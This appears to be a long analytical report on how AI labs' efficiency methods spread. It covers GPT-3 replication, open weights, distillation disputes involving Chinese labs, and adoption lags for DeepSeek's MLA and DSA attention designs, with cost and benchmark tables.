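Code is tied to hardware. DeepSeek wrote FlashMLA for Nvidia's Hopper chips, so companies with other chips need a different version. They also need engineers who can keep such software running across hundreds of chips. A lab can refuse to release its code, but once the code is public under an open licence, the lab has no practical way to take it back.

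### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in a paper in May 2020. Its spread is a well-documented early case of a method spreading through both papers and code. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models to find out who could build such a model and what hindered others.

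DeepMind, Google's London lab, had a model better than GPT-3, called Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. But the first deliberate attempt to reproduce GPT-3 that succeeded was Meta's OPT-175B, 23 months after the paper. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried but failed.

Cottier estimates that the computing for GPT-3 cost about $49 million, including trial and error, with a 90% interval of $15 million to $130 million. The estimate for OPT-175B, Meta's later model, is $6 million, and its core team had 11 people instead of 25. Part of the drop in cost came from hardware, since Meta's chips could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Cottier attributes some of the rest to ideas and software that other developers had released in the meantime.

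Getting enough compute was the main obstacle for most would-be copiers, followed by finding experienced engineers. Data and ideas were smaller obstacles, because data was cheap by comparison and most of the ideas were public. Money could make up for some lack of skill. Cottier estimates that a lab with $10 million for compute needed about four people with two years' experience between them. With $2 million, a lab had so little room for error that only the top three to seven labs had the necessary talent and equipment.

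DeepMind and Google, by contrast, already had the chips, data and engineers, but they seem to have lacked the conviction that simply making a language model larger would pay off so reliably. OpenAI's papers convinced them. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had not published, someone else would have made the same discovery about six months later, with an interval of one to 18 months.

Cottier uses the term "diffusion cascade" for the way each release makes the next replication easier. A lab may keep its model closed, but other developers publish data sets, smaller models, training software and descriptions of their methods that gradually fill in what the first lab left out. For example, Meta built part of OPT-175B's code on Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free program for training large models across many chips. EleutherAI also built on Megatron-LM, though one of its engineers found the program fast but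 frustrating to extend. Meta then gave approved researchers access to OPT-175B's weights, so they did not have to train their own model.

These cases concern whole models, which are much more expensive to copy than a single efficiency method. They also date from a time when leading labs still described their models in some detail. Cottier predicted with 70% confidence that this would change, and frontier labs did become more secretive. The cascade has, if anything, become stronger since then, because DeepSeek and other Chinese developers now release far more than anyone did in 2020.

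### Downloadable weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives others the trained model itself. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Hugging Face hosts most downloads of such models. Its *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) describes how, after the release, teams stopped training large models from scratch and adapted R1 to their own purposes.

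Anyone who builds on a model's open weights also gets the efficiency methods built into the model. In November 2025 the American company Deep Cogito released Cogito v2.1, which Hugging Face called the leading US open-weight model of the time. Deep Cogito had fine-tuned it from DeepSeek-V3, adjusting V3's parameters with some further training. Cogito v2.1 therefore had V3's small cache and mixture of experts, and Deep Cogito did not have to work out how to train either.

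A model's weights do not contain the training data or show how the developer arrived at them. In an interview with Schneider and Hauser (2024), *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, the investor Alessio Fanelli used the example of Soviet chipmakers to argue that a copier can reproduce much of the end product but not the process behind it, and so soon falls behind again. Someone who stole GPT-4's weights at the time of the interview would have had a model that was already two years old. Fanelli's podcast co-host, Shawn Wang, added that weights are useless without matching software, which engineers can only sometimes work out from the weights.

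Adapting an open model is cheap. Fanelli put fine-tuning at roughly $1,000, against roughly $20 million to train the original. Running a very large model is still expensive, since each of V3's serving units uses 320 chips. Some buyers also rule out models because of their country of origin, and Hugging Face notes that Western organisations often look for non-Chinese models for commercial use.

### People who change employer

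Researchers know things that their employers never write down, including which promising ideas failed and which settings make a large training run unstable. Wang told Schneider and Hauser that much unpublished work gets out at San Francisco parties, among people who studied or worked together. Researchers also leave their jobs often, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. They are not allowed to take code or documents, but they can use what they have learned.

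Some of the most successful AI companies were founded by people who had left other labs. Two of Mistral's three founders had helped write the LLaMA paper at Meta, and Fanelli thought Mistral's own model was better than LLaMA for its size. Fanelli gave Anthropic as a counterexample, because its founders came from OpenAI but its early Claude models only matched GPT-3.5 when OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-4. Anthropic has since caught up, so the knowledge it lacked evidently didn't hold it back permanently.

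An employee who moves to a rival lab can't bring the old lab's computers or the software built around them. Wang expected this to matter most for the largest training runs, which depend on hard-won experience with a particular installation, such as the data centre Microsoft built for OpenAI.

Employers can slow the spread of methods through hiring by paying researchers enough to stay. Epoch AI puts early-career research pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Researchers have moved from richer labs to poorer ones, such as from OpenAI to Mistral, but higher pay is a reason to move in the other direction. It is hard to tell how much methods spread through hiring. Wang and Fanelli are well-connected observers, but they gave examples and had no count of the methods that moved.

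### Reconstruction from a finished product

Sometimes a rival lab only needs to know that something can be done. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. After one lab has a breakthrough, others put serious effort into a problem they might previously have considered hopeless.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a clear example because DeepMind had described the design only in outline when a small academic team set out to copy it. The team knew that the system took in sets of related protein sequences, processed them with attention, and produced a three-dimensional structure directly, but not its exact architecture, training objective, or training tricks. Within seven months they had built RoseTTAFold. The papers on the two systems came out on the same day in July 2021, so DeepMind's paper can't have helped them.

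RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, scoring about 80% to AlphaFold 2's 90% on one measure of how well predicted protein shapes fit the real ones. Epoch AI estimates that it used about half as much training compute, 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations against 3 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

Reasoning models spread in a similar way. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. It had trained the model to reason at length before answering, and it hid the full reasoning from users. Within months, several other labs had their own reasoning models, including DeepSeek with R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and o1 perhaps ten times that, but calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. Epoch also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's result in only about two weeks. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true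 lags were longer than these dates suggest.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting around o1's restrictions to collect its hidden reasoning. If that is true, R1 was partly distilled from o1 rather than purely reconstructed, and how quickly DeepSeek followed o1 is weaker evidence of how much engineers can work out for themselves.

A lab that reconstructs a rival's method pays for nearly all of the research and then for a training run. In Epoch AI's example, such a run might take three months, and the leading lab keeps improving in the meantime. Secrecy about the details makes reconstruction slower and more expensive, but a lab that wants to sell a product has to show what the product can do.

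Efficiency methods are harder to reconstruct than new abilities because a customer can see that a model solves olympiad problems but can't see the size of its cache. A low price may be a sign of an efficient method, but it may also be a discount, as DeepSeek's price changes in 2026 showed.

### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many prompts, keeps the useful answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The term originally referred only to training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the single token the teacher chose. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all of these probabilities. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo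 3, therefore prefers to call the current practice training on synthetic data.

Claude's answers don't show how Anthropic stores its cache or arranges its experts. A lab that trains on them might end up with a more capable model, but the cost of serving that model will still depend on its own design and software. The lab saves some of the compute and research it would have needed to reach the same level alone. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this also appeals to companies short of chips because the developer pays for an expensive query once and can reuse the answer many times.

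The clearest public example is DeepSeek's own. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the results, in percent correct:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
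| Qwen distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen distilled from R1 | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen distilled from R1 | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half on the other two tests. For the same score, the distilled models are estimated to have needed several times less pre-training compute on GPQA and several orders of magnitude less on MATH. Because the results vary so much between tests, Epoch AI warns against relying on any single one.

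Distillation seems to save less compute across a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, but the mini models do much worse on some tests, especially those requiring a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI concludes that distillation might cut the compute needed for broadly similar ability several-fold, but calls the evidence weak.

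Buying a rival model's answers is cheap. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange. They would cost $2.5 million at $25 per million tokens, Anthropic's list price for output from its top model in April 2026. The real cost was probably lower, since input tokens and weaker models cost less. Even $2.5 million is under 2% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in the first nine months of 2025.

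Turning the answers into a better model takes more work. Lambert notes that a particular teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Reinforcement learning also limits what a lab can copy, because the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, so the copying lab needs its own chips and efficient inference. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* concludes that distillation mainly helps at the start of post-training, particularly in a field that is new to the lab, and that it contributes less to the final result as labs do more reinforcement learning.

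### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the labs had gone through resellers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses, payment methods and other request data, in some cases to individual researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

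In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). By September, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two periods overlap, so the figures should not be added together.

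The same month, three US agencies made the same accusation in a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral and common technique and said American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. In at least one documented case, the US lab Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*.

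Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and notes that labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Cases differ in whether the model's developer permits it. Thinking Machines had a legal way to learn from an open Chinese model, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. Distillation itself is legal, and breaking those terms isn't the same as breaking the law.

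Some Chinese developers have published papers about training their models on the outputs of American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which AsiaOne published. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers wrote that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in other languages. Government documents encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but did not tell companies to use American models.

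Sources disagree about how much of Chinese labs' progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert was closer to the second view in February and did not consider distillation crucial to the labs' post-training. Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect, but that the data collected by Moonshot and MiniMax, perhaps 150 to 400 billion tokens, could meaningfully improve a model.

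Parts of the agencies' case are weak. Their list of models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. V3 dates from December 2024 and R1 from January 2025, so the newer models could only have contributed to later updates. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on large amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The White House official Michael Kratsios had made a similar accusation in July (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Lambert thinks the two releases were too close together for Fable 5 to have had much influence on K3, though Moonshot may well have collected the data anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models.

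The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the student model. Still, Lambert's assessment came before the Alibaba figures. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, 151 million would total about 1.5 trillion tokens, several times the amount Lambert considered substantial. But the point about reinforcement learning also applies to Alibaba, and Epoch AI's several-fold estimate leaves much to be explained by a lab's own work. The evidence therefore fits "one important factor" better than "the main reason".

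American labs can make distillation harder but probably can't stop it. They ban accounts, hide their models' reasoning and share information about suspicious traffic, and the agencies advise them to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. Resellers adapt quickly. Anthropic found one running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation requests mixed among ordinary ones. A lab could also keep its best model off the market and give up the revenue. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete block would be a temporary setback, worse for independent labs than for large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

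### Why some labs publish and others don't

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that secrecy gives only temporary protection in a fast-moving field, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's lasting advantage as its team and what the team had learned. In his view, the company lost nothing by publishing and earned respect that helped it attract good people.

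Mark Zuckerberg gave a more commercial reason that same month, when Meta was still committed to open models, writing among other arguments that outside developers would help improve them. Wang told Schneider and Hauser that he saw openness as a recruiting tool for Meta and as marketing for Mistral, which gave away its smaller models and sold access to a better one. Baidu later cited DeepSeek's success as a reason for giving up its commitment to closed models, and went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025.

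In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of such models as its reasons for not disclosing GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. Both motives predate the report. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Anthropic makes a similar safety argument about distillation, warning that copied models are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards.

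The safety concern may be sincere, but it also suits the companies' commercial interests, and their public statements don't show which matters more. A leader has less reason to spend billions on research if rivals can copy the results at once. A challenger has less to lose by publishing and needs the attention more. The labs' behaviour fits this explanation fairly well. Alibaba releases most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Meta argued for openness while it was trying to catch up, but by early 2026 it was reportedly planning to release its next model closed, with open versions to follow eventually.

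## Who adopted DeepSeek's methods, and how long did it take?

Publishing a model's weights also reveals how the model was built, so anyone can check whether it uses a DeepSeek method. By November 2026, Moonshot, Z.ai, Tencent, Baidu and the French company Mistral had all used both MLA and DSA in at least one model. The table shows the number of calendar months from when DeepSeek first published each method to when each adopter released its first large model using it.

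| Method and first publication | Adopted in | Released | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLA (DeepSeek-V2, May 2024) | Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 14 |
| MLA | Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 19 |
| MLA | GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 21 |
| MLA | Hy4 preview (Tencent) | August 2026 | 27 |
| DSA (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025) | GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 5 |
| DSA | Hy4 preview (Tencent) | August 2026 | 11 |
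| DSA | Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 13 |
| DSA | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 14 |
| Heavily Compressed Attention (DeepSeek-V4, April 2026) | ERNIE 5.5 Flash (Baidu) | November 2026 | 7 |

The 2026 dates come from Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs. Mistral Large 3 came out on 2 December 2025, according to dsebastien's *Mistral Large 3*. The table leaves out small models such as Z.ai's GLM-4.7-Flash, which already had MLA in January 2026. Each lag includes the months the adopter spent training its model, so the adopter chose the method before then. Z.ai must have chosen DSA very soon after DeepSeek described it.

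Some of these developers adopted most of a DeepSeek model's design in one step. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes Kimi K2 as a scaled-up DeepSeek-V3 and notes that Mistral Large 3 also adopted V3's architecture. A Hugging Face copy of Moonshot's files for the later Kimi K2.6 still includes one named "configuration_deepseek.py". Mistral trained Large 3 from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia chips, so it used DeepSeek's design but not its weights. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* credits Nvidia's engineers with making the new models run efficiently in the serving frameworks TensorRT-LLM and SGLang.

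### Why DSA spread faster

The lags are shorter for DSA than for MLA, but the comparison overstates how much faster DSA spread. For both Z.ai and Tencent, the first large model with MLA also had DSA, so their DSA lags are 16 months shorter only because DeepSeek published DSA 16 months after MLA. Moonshot and Mistral adopted the methods separately. Moonshot took 14 months for each, while Mistral took 19 months for MLA and 13 for DSA. DSA was also only 14 months old in November 2026, so any lab that takes longer than that to adopt it could not yet appear in the table.

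A fairer comparison uses the same period after each method's publication. In a little over 14 months, seven outside developers in Raschka's gallery adopted DSA: the five named above, plus the developers of Russia's GigaChat and of Naive-N0.5-Flash. Only Moonshot had adopted MLA in the same time after its publication. Most of the gallery's entries date from 2026, so it probably misses more early users of MLA than of DSA, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference of seven to one.

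The best explanation is that developers can add DSA to a model they have already trained. MLA determines what the cache stores, and developers normally build it in from the start of training, so a lab that wants to adopt it has to wait for its next large training run. Adding DSA can be much faster, as Moonshot's latest models show. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 with MLA in 24 of its 93 layers. It then trained K3 further to make K3.1 Pro, which followed 100 days later with DSA in those 24 layers, as Raschka describes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The other 69 layers stayed the same.

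DSpark, DeepSeek's method for drafting several tokens at once, is also an add-on, and it spread even faster. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash with DSpark on 10 September 2026. MiniMax's M3.1-Flash had a DSpark component by 19 October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had one by 12 November.

The earlier spread of MLA also helped. DeepSeek built DSA on top of MLA, and Moonshot, Mistral and Z.ai already had models with MLA when they adopted DSA. DSA doesn't require MLA, though. The Chinese video company Kuaishou put DSA into a model with grouped-query attention, according to Kuaishou Tech's *Keye-VL-2.0 Brings DeepSeek Sparse Attention to Multimodal AI*, and Naive-N0.5-Flash also combines the two.

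Serving software was another advantage. In vLLM's *Hy4-preview Usage Guide*, operators run Tencent's model by selecting the FLASHMLA_SPARSE option, so they don't have to write their own attention code.

Two other changes probably mattered, though it is hard to say how much. Far more engineers were reading DeepSeek's papers in late 2025 than in May 2024, when the company was little known. AI agents had also made long texts common, and DSA saves the most compute on long texts.

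### What Z.ai did with GLM-5

GLM-5 is the best-documented case. The model has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token. Z.ai and Tsinghua University trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens and added DSA only after the base model's last training stage, when the model could already handle texts of 200,000 tokens (*GLM-5*, 2026).

They followed DeepSeek's two-step recipe, using about 2.8 billion tokens to train the indexer (the part that scores earlier tokens) and another 20 billion to train the whole model. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens for the second step, 47 times as many.

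By the rough rule of six operations per active parameter per token, Z.ai's 20 billion tokens would take about 4.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. That would cost $8,000 to $18,000 at the range of costs that Denain and Wu's formula gives for H800 chips. On the same basis, DeepSeek's second step would cost $340,000 to $780,000. Attention over very long sequences adds to both figures, possibly making them several times higher, and neither includes the experiments beforehand. Still, the extra training was a tiny expense for Z.ai, which had just trained a model on 28.5 trillion tokens.

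DeepSeek may not have tried to find the smallest amount of training that would work. Z.ai already knew the method worked and could look for a way to apply it with less training.

The resulting model did about as well as the version with ordinary MLA. On tests with 128,000-token texts, it scored 86.0 on SQuAD, which tests answering questions from a passage, compared with 79.7 for the MLA version. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several places, it scored 63.0, compared with 66.3. The two versions tied after Z.ai fine-tuned them on the same examples.

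Z.ai reports that DSA cuts attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts. That saving is modest given that DSA attends to only one token in 62 at a length of 128,000 tokens, probably because the indexer still has to score every earlier token in every layer. Z.ai also says its agents can handle texts of that length at half the GPU cost. The overall saving is probably smaller, because halving the cost would require the full twofold cut in attention computation and a model that spent nearly all its compute on attention.

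Before choosing DSA, Z.ai tested other ways to reduce the compute that attention needs. It replaced half the attention layers of an older 9-billion-parameter model with a kind that uses less compute, and trained each version on 190 billion tokens. The table shows how many points each version lost on RULER, a set of long-text tests, on texts of 128,000 tokens.

| Replacement for half the layers | Points lost |
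|---|---|
| Sliding windows (only recent tokens), in every second layer | 30.4 |
| Sliding windows, in layers chosen by a search | 5.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a running summary instead of a cache) | 11.3 |
| SimpleGDN, Z.ai's simpler version of Gated DeltaNet | 8.3 |

Another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, lost only 0.35 points with DSA in every layer after 150 billion tokens of training. It had lost 7.9 points after the indexer's warm-up alone, so the second step was necessary. The comparison favours DSA, but it is indirect because Z.ai used a different base model. *GLM-5* also calls DSA "lossless by construction", which is too strong because the indexer can fail to select a token that matters, even though the cache keeps every token.

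MLA was harder to adopt. In Z.ai's early tests, it did worse than grouped-query attention with eight shared sets of keys and values. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 48.9 against 53.3. The problem came from combining MLA with Muon, the training algorithm Z.ai used, which adjusted each large matrix for all the attention heads as a single block. Z.ai split these matrices by head so that each part could change at its own rate, which raised the BBH score to 51.8. Z.ai says this version matches grouped-query attention, although it still trailed by 1.5 to 2.6 points on the reasoning, arithmetic and coding tests.

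Z.ai also had to adapt MLA to its chips. MLA reduces memory reads, but it compares longer vectors when generating each token, with 576 numbers instead of the 128 in grouped-query attention. DeepSeek had chosen the number of heads in V3 to suit the H800, so copying V3's settings would have produced a worse model for other hardware. Z.ai used a third fewer heads and made each one wider, which kept training compute the same and reduced the compute needed to generate each token.

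### How adopters improved DSA

The indexer was the obvious part of DSA to improve, since its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026), at Z.ai and Tsinghua, reduced this computation in *IndexCache*. They found that neighbouring layers choose 70% to 100% of the same tokens, so most layers could reuse another layer's choice instead of running their own indexer.

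Their program removes indexers one at a time. At each step, it tests the removal of each remaining indexer and drops the one whose absence least increases the model's prediction error on a fixed sample of text. In a model with 47 layers, the first 20 or so removals did almost no harm, while removals after about the 35th did much more. Keeping every fourth indexer without this search noticeably reduced quality. A developer can avoid the search by training each remaining indexer to serve several layers, after which evenly spaced indexers work about as well as the full set.

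The table shows the speed of a 30-billion-parameter model with all its indexers and with a quarter of them.

| Text length (tokens) | Reading the prompt, all indexers | A quarter | Writing, all indexers | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.57 s | 0.45 s | 73.5 tokens/s | 91 tokens/s |
| 60,000 | 3.38 s | 2.59 s | 67 tokens/s | 89.5 tokens/s |
| 120,000 | 8.57 s | 5.66 s | 63 tokens/s | 88 tokens/s |
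| 200,000 | 19.5 s | 10.7 s | 58 tokens/s | 86 tokens/s |

The gain was smaller on GLM-5 itself. In preliminary tests, removing half the indexers made the model about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

Z.ai published *IndexCache* in March 2026 and in June released GLM-5.2, which uses a similar scheme where three layers reuse each selection. Similar schemes appeared in Tencent's Hy4 preview in August, Mistral Large 4 in October, and LongCat-2.5, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, in November. Tencent's *Hy4 preview* credits both DeepSeek and GLM as inspirations for its attention design. An improvement by one adopter therefore reached others five to eight months after publication.

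DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, after GLM-5.2, also reuses selections across layers. DeepSeek could have taken the idea from Z.ai. It could also have reached it independently, because other researchers had already noticed that neighbouring layers favour the same tokens, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

Reusing selections also saves some memory, because DSA's indexer adds a short key to the cache for every token. When Moonshot switched K3's 24 layers to DSA, the cache grew from 27 to 33 KiB per token, by Raschka's figures. The cache takes 107 KiB per token in GLM-5 and 93 in GLM-5.2.

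*LatentIndex* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead has groups of layers share a compressed store of keys, while each layer still selects its own tokens. Sharing across four layers cut the indexer's storage in DeepSeek-V3.2 by 61%. The selected tokens also captured up to 3.3 percentage points more of the model's attention than those chosen with IndexCache. The method needs no further training, so developers could apply it to models they already have.

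### How common the methods are

In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka counts the designs of 138 model entries in the gallery. An entry can appear in several rows.

| Design | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention and close relatives | 96 | 70% |
| MLA and close relatives | 36 | 26% |
| DSA | 14 | 10% |
| Reuse of token selections across layers | 6 | 4% |

These shares don't measure how widely developers use each method. Raschka selects the models, and each gets one entry regardless of how many people use it. Six of the 36 MLA entries are DeepSeek's own. The other 30 come from 12 developers, but Moonshot and Z.ai account for 12 of them, many of which are updates of the same model. DSA's 14 entries include one from DeepSeek and five from Z.ai, but they omit Kuaishou's model and DeepSeek's V4 models, which Raschka counts separately even though they apply DSA to compressed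 entries.

The use of MLA varies greatly with model size, and it is the more common choice among very large open-weight models. Of the 35 entries with at least 500 billion parameters, 25 use MLA, or 20 of 30 excluding DeepSeek's own. The grouped-query row includes many small models, some designed for phones and laptops, which don't need to serve thousands of users at once.

Several large developers have nonetheless chosen other designs. Xiaomi's MiMo models use grouped-query attention and limit most layers to a window of recent tokens. Nvidia's Nemotron models mostly use Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of a growing cache. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. MiniMax stayed with plain grouped-query attention in M2.5, which came out within a day of GLM-5. M2.5 was still popular, which Raschka attributes partly to its smaller size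 and low price.

Some of these developers have since created their own sparse attention methods rather than adopting DeepSeek's version, DSA. MiniMax introduced one in June 2026, Alibaba in August and StepFun in September. Like DSA, Alibaba's and StepFun's methods use an indexer to choose what the model reads, but they select small blocks of tokens rather than individual tokens.

Tan, Shen and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*. They examined 59 releases from 14 model families between 2022 and September 2026 and found that designs were becoming more varied, with no single type of attention becoming dominant. They also chose their sample by hand, and Alibaba has a competing design, but the gallery shows the same variety.

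### Methods from other developers

DeepSeek also adopts other people's methods, sometimes slowly. Jordan and colleagues published Muon in 2024, and Z.ai was using it by July 2025, in GLM-4.5. DeepSeek switched to it with V4 in April 2026, at least 15 months after it was published. *DeepSeek-V4* cites both Jordan's work and a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues at Moonshot, a Chinese competitor. Liu's team had tested Muon on larger models, which did much to show that it was worth using.

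Moonshot's best-known contribution is Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size memory that the layer updates at every token. These layers need no more memory for long texts than for short ones, but they can't look up an individual earlier token exactly, so developers combine them with some ordinary attention. *Kimi Linear* introduced the method in October 2025, and Moonshot released fast chip code, an implementation for vLLM and a trained model.

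The South Korean company Upstage used Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention in Solar Open 2 on 22 July 2026, five days before Moonshot released Kimi K3, its own first flagship with the method. Ant Group's Ling 3.0 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash followed in August. Z.ai's model combines 34 layers of Kimi Delta Attention with 11 that use MLA and DSA, so it uses methods from both Moonshot and DeepSeek. The lags of nine to ten months are within the range for DSA, which suggests that methods from other open developers can spread about as quickly as DeepSeek's.

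Methods also spread from the United States to China. In March 2026, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super introduced a mixture of experts that works on compressed data. Kimi K3 had essentially the same component in July, according to Raschka.

### What can outsiders tell about the closed labs?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't check whether those models use MLA or DSA. The main evidence is what the labs' leaders and staff have said, and the open models that some closed labs have released.

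In January 2025, Amodei wrote that he expected American labs to soon apply any of DeepSeek's efficiency innovations they had not already discovered. He also wrote that American companies would match DeepSeek's low costs without copying it, because their own costs were falling at the usual rate. These statements seem to conflict, but they can both be true if the American labs already had most of what DeepSeek found and needed only a few of its innovations.

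He supports the second statement with a short calculation. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and estimated that V3 was about a factor of two behind the leading American models on the cost curve. A model like V3 should therefore cost about an eighth as much to train as American models from a year earlier. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $30 million, the trend implies a cost of about $4 million, and DeepSeek's $5.6 million is unremarkable.

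The result depends heavily on Amodei's guess of a fourfold improvement each year. He also cites his team's 2020 estimate of a 1.68-fold yearly improvement from better algorithms alone. At that rate, the expected cost would be about $9 million, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend. Amodei had good reasons to think progress had sped up since 2020, but his judgement relies partly on Anthropic's internal costs, which outsiders can't check.

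Amodei called DeepSeek's handling of the KV cache and its use of mixture of experts particularly innovative. The following month, he again told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had made some important innovations. His comments suggest that Anthropic had not already found exactly the same methods, but they don't show that Anthropic later used them.

In late January 2025, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote on X that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He was talking about reasoning rather than efficiency, and his comment supports the view that labs often make the same discoveries separately. Also in late January, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta hoped to implement some of DeepSeek's advances in its systems. That is the clearest public statement by a large American developer that it intended to adopt DeepSeek's work.

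Meta's later models show no sign of DeepSeek's attention methods. Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that Meta released in October 2026, uses grouped-query attention and limits attention to a window of recent tokens in three of every four layers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma, xAI's Grok 2.5 and Amazon's Ergo also use grouped-query attention. OpenAI released GPT-OSS 15 months after DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention (MLA), so it had time to use the method.

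Open models are only weak evidence about the same companies' closed models. A lab may keep its best methods out of a model it gives away, and many open models are much smaller than the flagships. A model's architecture also doesn't show how the developer trained or served it. Meta could have used DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic, scheduling or code for moving data between chips without changing its models' architecture.

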